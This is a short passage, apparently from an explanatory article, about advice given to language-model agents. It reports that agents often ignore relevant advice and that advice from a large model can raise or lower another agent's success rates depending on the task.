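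Finally, the standard protocol assumes that the student always follows advice, but language models don't always do so. In 58% of the coding tasks that still failed with ARIA, the main cause was that the agent received relevant advice and ignored it, a problem that better timing can't fix.

Following all advice can also make an agent perform worse. In Polezhaev and colleagues' experiments, advice from the large model Kimi K3 raised another model's success rate on retail tasks from 50% to 60% but lowered it on airline tasks from 74% to 63%. On questions that required combining several documents, Kimi K3's own score fell from 39% to 30% when a second copy of the model advised it. Advice from a much smaller model, trained on the results of its suggestions, raised the score to 51%. That training took thousands of trial suggestions, more than a human advisor could make.
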